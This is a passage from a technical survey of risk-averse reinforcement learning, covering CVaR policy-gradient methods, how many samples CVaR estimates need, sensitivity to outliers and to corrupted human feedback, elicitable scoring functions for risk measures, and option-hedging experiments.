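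In these tests, the risk-neutral and risk-averse policies hardly conflict, because the noise on the right half of the ground has zero mean and leaves a risk-neutral agent indifferent between left and right. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) gave an extra 70 points for landing on the right, which makes landing there worth 70 more on average but about 70 less under CVaR at α = 0.2. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy and landed on the right.

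### Capping good returns

Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its return X at a fixed value C, so they maximise E[min(X, C)]. They prove that any policy that maximises this is CVaR-optimal if C is the VaR of the best policy. The approach is another form of the target method from an earlier section, because min(X, C) equals C minus the shortfall below C. The reward at each step is the increase in the capped running total, and the policy observes the reward collected so far.

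Here a run above the cap counts as C, which is more than a failed run gets, so the agent can learn from the difference. In the standard gradient, both runs could contribute nothing.

The VaR of the best policy is unknown, so the program moves C a little towards the VaR of each new batch. Early in training, however, that VaR may be the value at the barrier. Capping would then make all returns equal, and the plateau would reappear. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for C, usually slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

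They compared capping with the standard gradient and with a CVaR version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their Guarded Maze is harder than the original because every step subtracts 1 from the return, for up to 161 steps. The table shows the outcomes of six training runs for each method at α = 0.05.

| Method | Learned the long path | Learned the short path | Never learned to reach the target |
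|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| PPO on the worst 5 per cent | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a six-round version of Bäuerle and Ott's betting game, training with the standard gradient produced a policy that bet nothing, and capping reached a higher CVaR at α = 0.2. On a road network where an autonomous car chooses its route, capping and PPO performed about equally, except that two of PPO's eight training runs failed to reach the goal.

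The method's weak point is the choice of minimum cap. In the betting game, the best choice was the VaR of the optimal policy, consistent with the theorem. In both mazes, this choice led to the short path, and a much lower minimum worked better. They suggest that the short path is simpler to find, and that under a low cap the length of a path doesn't matter at first, so the agent keeps exploring. The theorem describes the best policy for a given cap, but does not determine which policy a learning algorithm finds first. In Lunar Lander, the do-nothing minimum did not work reliably either, so they used the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 extra training steps to obtain. With that minimum, the agent learned to land on the left.

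### Learning from quantiles

CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels up to α, and VaR has a Bellman equation that can learn from every transition. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to maximise

(1 − ω) · CVaR_α(X) + ω · (average of VaR_u(X) over u from 0 to α)

Both parts have the same value, so the objective does not change. Only the second part's gradient uses the good runs, and the number ω sets that gradient's share of each update.

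The program learns the quantiles of the return from each state. At the start of a run, it draws a level u between 0 and α, and after each reward it adjusts u to match the return that the agent still needs. An action then gets a credit of u if the outcome reaches the predicted u-quantile, and u − 1 if it falls short. At u = 0.05, the credits are 0.05 and −0.95, so the average credit is positive if the action falls short less than 5 per cent of the time.

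Each method used only 20 runs per update and was tested with ten random seeds. In the small maze at α = 0.1, the standard gradient failed, capping failed to learn the long path with some seeds, and the quantile method learned it quickly and reliably. In Lunar Lander at α = 0.2, only the quantile method landed on the left almost every time, while the mixture was barely better than the standard gradient. In a balancing task with a noisy region, capping earned high returns but did not consistently stay out of that region, and the standard gradient stayed out but learned slowly. The quantile method earned high returns and consistently stayed out.

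Some features of this comparison favour the new method. In the maze, Luo and Delage set the cap at the VaR of the optimal policy, which Mead and colleagues had found to fail in their own mazes. Luo and Delage's Lunar Lander has no bonus for landing on the right, so it does not test a case where the neutral and cautious policies conflict. They also left out the 2022 method because it requires control of the environment.

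Luo and Delage left two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, out of their experiments, although the mixture had done well on both in 2024. The earlier paper had called the standard gradient a failure on these robots because they stayed near their starting point. Luo and Delage observe that policies can earn high returns in these tasks while wandering near the start, so it is unclear what cautious behaviour would look like.

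Like the mixture and the standard gradient in these tests, the quantile method learns a policy that depends only on the current state, but the best policy for a static CVaR may also depend on the rewards collected so far. Because ω is gradually lowered to 0, training ends with the ordinary CVaR gradient, with the same guarantees and the same possible stationary points. Luo and Delage leave open whether the quantile updates alone would converge to the best state-based policy from an arbitrary start.

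## How well can risk be estimated from samples?

A program that learns from experience has only a sample of returns, and a cautious objective depends on the worst returns, where data are scarcest. The usual estimate of CVaR sorts N returns and averages the worst αN of them. For example, the bet that wins 50 with probability 0.99 and loses 950 otherwise has a CVaR of −150 at α = 0.05. Someone who plays it 100 times and averages the five worst results gets 50 if there were no losses, −150 if there was one and −350 if there were two. The chance of no losses is 0.37, so the bet looks riskless in more than a third of such samples.

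### How the error grows as α shrinks

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the VaR minus 1/α times the mean shortfall below it. A small error in the VaR hardly matters, because the formula is at its maximum there. For large N, the typical error (the standard error) is therefore about

(standard deviation of max(0, VaR − X)) / (α√N)

A return falls below the VaR with probability at most α. If all returns lie within a range of width D, the variance of the shortfall is at most αD², so the typical error with N runs is at most D/√(αN). Dividing α by four doubles this bound, and bringing it back to its earlier value takes four times as many runs.

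When returns are unbounded, the error can grow faster. The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate CVaR as accurately as the mean can be estimated from 1,000 runs. In the last column, the return is a loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Its variance is finite, but very large losses occasionally occur.

| Risk level α | Normal returns | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
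| 0.5 | 1,360 | 3,700 |
| 0.1 | 3,710 | 60,300 |
| 0.05 | 6,080 | 194,000 |
| 0.01 | 21,100 | 2,870,000 |

For the heavy-tailed losses, the error grows roughly as α to the power −5/6, which is close to 1/α.

Theoretical guarantees also depend on the tail. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) has bounds for VaR that need no assumption about the tail, while its bounds for CVaR assume a light one. For heavy tails, one known method truncates extreme returns before averaging. According to *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails* (2020), the guarantee for that method limits the probability of an error above a small ε to

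6 · exp(−Nα³ε⁴/B)

where B is a constant. Halving ε then takes 16 times as many runs instead of the usual four. The 2020 paper proves much stronger bounds under a mild condition on the distribution near the VaR.

More data reduces sampling noise, but it does not correct a wrong model. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider a return that is 0 with probability p, where p is at most α, and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α. If a model has p wrong by 0.01, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is wrong by 0.2, which is twenty times as much. Cherrat and colleagues prove that CVaR can magnify the average error in the quantiles of a learned distribution by at most a factor of 1/α. No such limit exists for spectral measures that give unlimited weight to the worst quantiles. These measures are coherent, but a tiny error in the distribution can change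 their value by a fixed amount.

The number of runs needed for the entropic measure is harder to choose in advance, because it depends on the policy. For normal returns with standard deviation σ, Cherrat and colleagues' bound on the noise in a gradient estimate is exp(β²σ²) times the bound for the mean. The corresponding factor for CVaR is 1/α. When βσ = 2, the entropic factor is about 55, comparable to CVaR at α = 0.018. At the same β, a policy with twice the standard deviation has a factor of almost nine million.

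### One extreme outcome

Suppose an error in the records gives the lottery from the earlier sections, which loses 50 or wins 100, a spurious outcome of −1,000,000 with probability 0.001. At α = 0.05 its VaR stays at −50, but its CVaR becomes

(0.001 × (−1,000,000) + 0.049 × (−50)) / 0.05 ≈ −20,049

The outlier has lowered CVaR by about 20,000 and the mean by only about 1,000. An outlier ten times as large would lower each by about ten times as much.

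Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small contamination of this kind can move any law-invariant coherent measure by any distance, on probability spaces without atoms. They state the result for costs. For returns, the proof uses the earlier result that spectral measures are convex in the distribution. If an outcome κ gets probability ε and the original return X keeps the rest, then

φ(mixture) ≤ (1 − ε) · φ(X) + ε · κ

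For any ε, however small, a low enough κ makes the right-hand side smaller than any chosen number. By Kusuoka's theorem, every other law-invariant coherent measure is a minimum of spectral measures, so it satisfies the same inequality.

VaR resists such an outlier as long as ε is smaller than α. It can still jump if the distribution has a gap at the quantile, but by no more than the size of the gap, however extreme the outlier. At α = 0.4 the lottery's VaR is 100, and the contamination above lowers it to −50, since the chance of a return below 100 rises from 0.4 to 0.4006. CVaR is insensitive to falsely high returns. An outlier of +1,000,000 leaves the lottery's CVaR at α = 0.05 unchanged, while the mean rises by about 1,000.

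Shapiro and Li acknowledge the counterargument that sensitivity to large losses is an advantage of CVaR, which is convincing if the outcome is real. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million should worry the owner of a lottery ticket, and a measure that ignores it is of little use for preventing disasters. If the outcome is a faulty sensor reading or a simulator bug, the sensitivity is harmful. The two cases can't be distinguished statistically, so someone has to check the extreme records. Clipping all returns at −1,000 would reduce the effect of the outlier from 20,000 to about 20, but it would do the same to a real catastrophe. The problem is smaller in an MDP with bounded rewards, where contamination can change CVaR by at most εD/α for returns in a range of width D. For the lottery's own range of 150, this bound is 3.

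The Basel Committee's change from VaR to expected shortfall has the same advantage and drawback. A bank's capital requirement now depends on the size of its losses beyond the VaR, which matters to a supervisor worried about bank failures. But it also depends more on a few extreme observations and on the model that generates them.

### When people supply the rewards, and some answers are false

Errors can also enter through the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the program receives no numerical reward, so it infers one that would explain people's choices between pairs of runs. Ni and Lai study this setting with the CVaR of the total reward as the objective. After each of K runs, a person compares the new run with a fixed reference run, and an adversary may reverse up to C of the K answers.

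Their algorithm gives less weight to a comparison if it concerns a kind of run about which the program still knows little, since a false answer there would distort the estimated reward most. It then plans with the augmented-state method, using the most favourable reward that is consistent with the weighted answers. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, its regret in CVaR over all runs is at most proportional to

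(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α

where d is the number of reward features and κ measures how strongly a difference in reward affects people's answers. The different powers of α come from the risk envelope. The worst-case weights average 1 over all runs, which keeps the noise from honest answers down to 1/√α. A single run can have a weight of 1/α, and the adversary may have corrupted exactly the answers that matter for such runs. Lowering α from 0.2 to 0.05 therefore doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

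Ni and Lai tested the algorithm on a small problem with nine possible actions and four outcomes, at α = 0.2 with 6,000 runs and 20 reversed answers. Its mean regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 over four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for corruption but weighted all answers equally had a regret between 5,367 and 5,505. A third version, which assumed that no answers were false, sometimes had lower regret than either, but its confidence sets stopped containing the true reward as the number of false answers grew. With 80 false answers, the sets failed in all ten trials, so this version's low regret came without a valid guarantee. The algorithm also needs an upper limit on C in advance, which may be hard to obtain from real people.

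### Why CVaR has no loss function of its own

In an actor-critic method, a neural-network critic rarely receives data from the same state twice, so it learns by minimising an average loss over many observed transitions. Squared error works for estimating the mean, because the average of (v − y)² over outcomes y is lowest when v is their mean.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, study which other summaries have such a loss. A summary T of a distribution is elicitable if there is a scoring function S(v, y), the penalty for predicting v when the outcome is y, whose average is lowest at v = T and nowhere else. VaR at level α is elicitable if the quantile is unique. Its score is

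α · max(0, y − v) + (1 − α) · max(0, v − y)

At α = 0.05, the penalty for predicting too high is 19 times the penalty for predicting too low by the same amount, so the best prediction is the 5 per cent quantile.

CVaR is not elicitable. At α = 0.6 the lottery has a CVaR of 0, the same as a sure 0. If a score for CVaR existed, its average would be lowest at v = 0 for both. Its average would also be lowest at 0 for a fair coin toss between them, because that average is the mean of the two separate averages. But the toss loses 50 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and wins 100 with probability 0.3, so its CVaR is 0.2 × (−50)/0.6 = −16.7. The average score would have to be lowest there instead, so no such score exists. Cherrat and colleagues cite a theorem of Ziegel that the mean is the only elicitable spectral measure.

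A supervisor can compare competing models' VaR forecasts by adding up each model's scores and preferring the lower total. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* concludes that CVaR forecasts can be compared this way only jointly with VaR forecasts. The paper identifies the expectile as the only measure that is both coherent and elicitable by itself, but still judges CVaR and the other spectral measures to have the most satisfactory properties overall.

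### A score for the pair

Fissler and Ziegel prove that VaR and CVaR are elicitable together, under mild conditions. Like CVaR, the variance is not elicitable alone but is elicitable together with the mean. Fissler and Ziegel extend their result to weighted averages of CVaRs at finitely many levels, provided the forecast also includes the quantile at each level.

For returns, a score for the pair can be written with any increasing and strictly convex function H, such as H(c) = exp(c). If q is the predicted VaR, c the predicted CVaR and x the observed return, the score is

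S(q, c, x) = −H(c) − H′(c) · (u − c), where u = q − max(0, q − x)/α

Since H′ is positive, the best q maximizes the average of u. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, this q is the VaR and the maximum average is the CVaR.

When q equals the VaR, the average score is minus the height of H's tangent at c, measured at the CVaR. H is strictly convex, so it lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. The tangent's height at the CVaR is therefore greatest, and the average score lowest, only when c equals the CVaR. This makes (VaR, CVaR) the only pair that minimizes the average score.

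Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea (2022), in *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used such scores to train critics for nested spectral measures. Earlier algorithms estimated the risk at each visited state by simulating many further transitions from it. For 1,000 runs of 250 steps, with 1,000 extra transitions per state, that requires 250 million simulated transitions. With the score, the loss can be computed from the 250,000 transitions of the original runs. The method also suits trading and medical trials, where nobody can return to a past state. Coache and colleagues prove that large enough networks can approximate the nested value to any accuracy.

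The critic has two networks. One predicts the VaR of the next reward plus the next state's value, and the other predicts how far the CVaR lies below that VaR, a number that is never negative. Training works backwards from the last step, so the targets at each step use values the critic has already learned.

The choice of H does not affect the minimum, but it affects how easily a program finds it. Zhang and Godin (2026) compared six choices in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*. One of them, written in terms of returns, is H(c) = −log(C − c), where C is a constant larger than any c. Its curvature is 1/(C − c)², so the loss is a hundred times flatter when c is 100 below C than when it is 10 below. Nested values become very low over many steps, which puts the critic in this flat region. They therefore divide the time horizon into blocks and shift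 the values in each block by a constant. Because of translation invariance, the shifts do not change the best policy. In their tests, training was unstable or diverged without the shifts.

Cherrat and colleagues train a critic to learn many quantiles of the return, each with its own VaR score instead of a joint score, and apply the risk measure afterwards. One critic can then serve several measures, whereas a joint score requires the levels in advance. The accuracy still depends on how much weight the measure gives the tail. In one test, the critic's values were too optimistic by 0.6 to 3.8 per cent for measures close to the mean, by about 12 per cent for CVaR at α = 0.01 and by more than 20 per cent for the entropic measure with β = 50.

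### Hedging an option

Hedging options is a common test for these methods. A call option lets its buyer purchase a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a given date. If the share ends above the strike, the seller has to pay the difference. The seller can offset this risk by holding some shares until then, but some risk remains because trading has costs and happens only at certain times. Under the textbook rule, delta hedging, the number of shares held equals the change in the option's price when the share price rises by one unit.

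Cherrat and colleagues chose a problem small enough that dynamic programming can provide reference solutions. The seller of a 30-day option on one share trades on ten dates and pays 1 per cent of the value of each trade. The table gives the CVaR of the final profit, as a percentage of the share price, when the price follows a standard random walk (geometric Brownian motion). This profit excludes the income from selling the option.

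| Strategy | CVaR at α = 0.5 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for static CVaR | −4.20 | −5.11 |
| Optimal for nested CVaR | −4.55 | −5.54 |
| Delta hedge | −4.96 | −5.98 |
| No hedge | −4.59 | −10.45 |

The nested strategy loses 8.4 per cent against the static one at both levels, because it optimises a different objective and ignores the profit made so far. In the static strategy, the number of shares to hold depends on past profit in 98 per cent of the states. The entropic strategy does not depend on past profit. It keeps the number of shares unchanged while that number is within a band, and otherwise trades to the nearer edge of the band. Among the learned strategies, the better entropic one scored 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points lower on CVaR at α = 0.1 than the strategy trained for that measure, depending on the price model.

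The time step also matters. For a delta hedge without trading costs, going from 5 to 100 trading dates raised the static CVaR at α = 0.5 from −0.64 to −0.15, since frequent trading makes the hedge more precise. But the nested value fell from −0.93 to −1.32, so the more precise hedge scores worse on the nested measure.

Zhang and Godin studied a larger hedging problem, in which the seller of a one-year option on a weighted average of four American bank shares can trade all four every day at a cost of 0.1 per cent. They simulated prices with a model fitted to ten years of data and tested each policy on 10,000 price paths. The table compares two policies trained at α = 0.05, with amounts in dollars. The option is worth about $12. The last three columns give the CVaR at α = 0.05 when the same policies hedge options of different lengths.

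| Objective in training | Mean profit, 12 months | Standard deviation, 12 months | CVaR, 12 months | CVaR, 6 months | CVaR, 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | 0.22 | 2.64 | −4.16 | −4.35 | −4.63 |
| Nested CVaR, logarithmic H | −1.11 | 1.71 | −4.89 | −3.64 | −3.58 |

The static policy is better over the full year, as expected, because that is the measure it optimises. It holds more shares, and their expected growth cushions against losses at the end. The nested policy is clearly better over the shorter periods, which Zhang and Godin consider a reason to prefer time-consistent objectives.

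The comparison may be unfair to the static objective. Zhang and Godin leave the cash account out of the state because CVaR is translation invariant. This is correct for the nested objective, but the best policy for static CVaR depends on the profit made so far. A static policy with that information might do better over the full year. The tested static policy's weakness on short options is also less surprising given that it was not trained to start from zero with two months to go.

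The critics were less accurate than the policies' hedging performance might suggest. For the policy in the table, the critic estimated the nested capital requirement at 137, while a separate estimate with many simulated transitions per state gave 150. With a flatter H, the critic gave 108 and the separate estimate 154. All four estimates are many times the static requirement of about 16. A seller who used the nested value as a price would ask well over 100 dollars for an option worth 12, although the same measure produced a reasonable hedge.

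The shortage of tail data also shows in the trained policies. The static policy trained at α = 0.01 had a CVaR of −9.42 at that level, while the static policy trained at α = 0.05 had a better CVaR at α = 0.01, −5.26. Zhang and Godin suspect that sparse samples made training unstable. When the number of runs is limited, training at α = 0.05 may therefore reduce risk at α = 0.01 more than training at α = 0.01 does.
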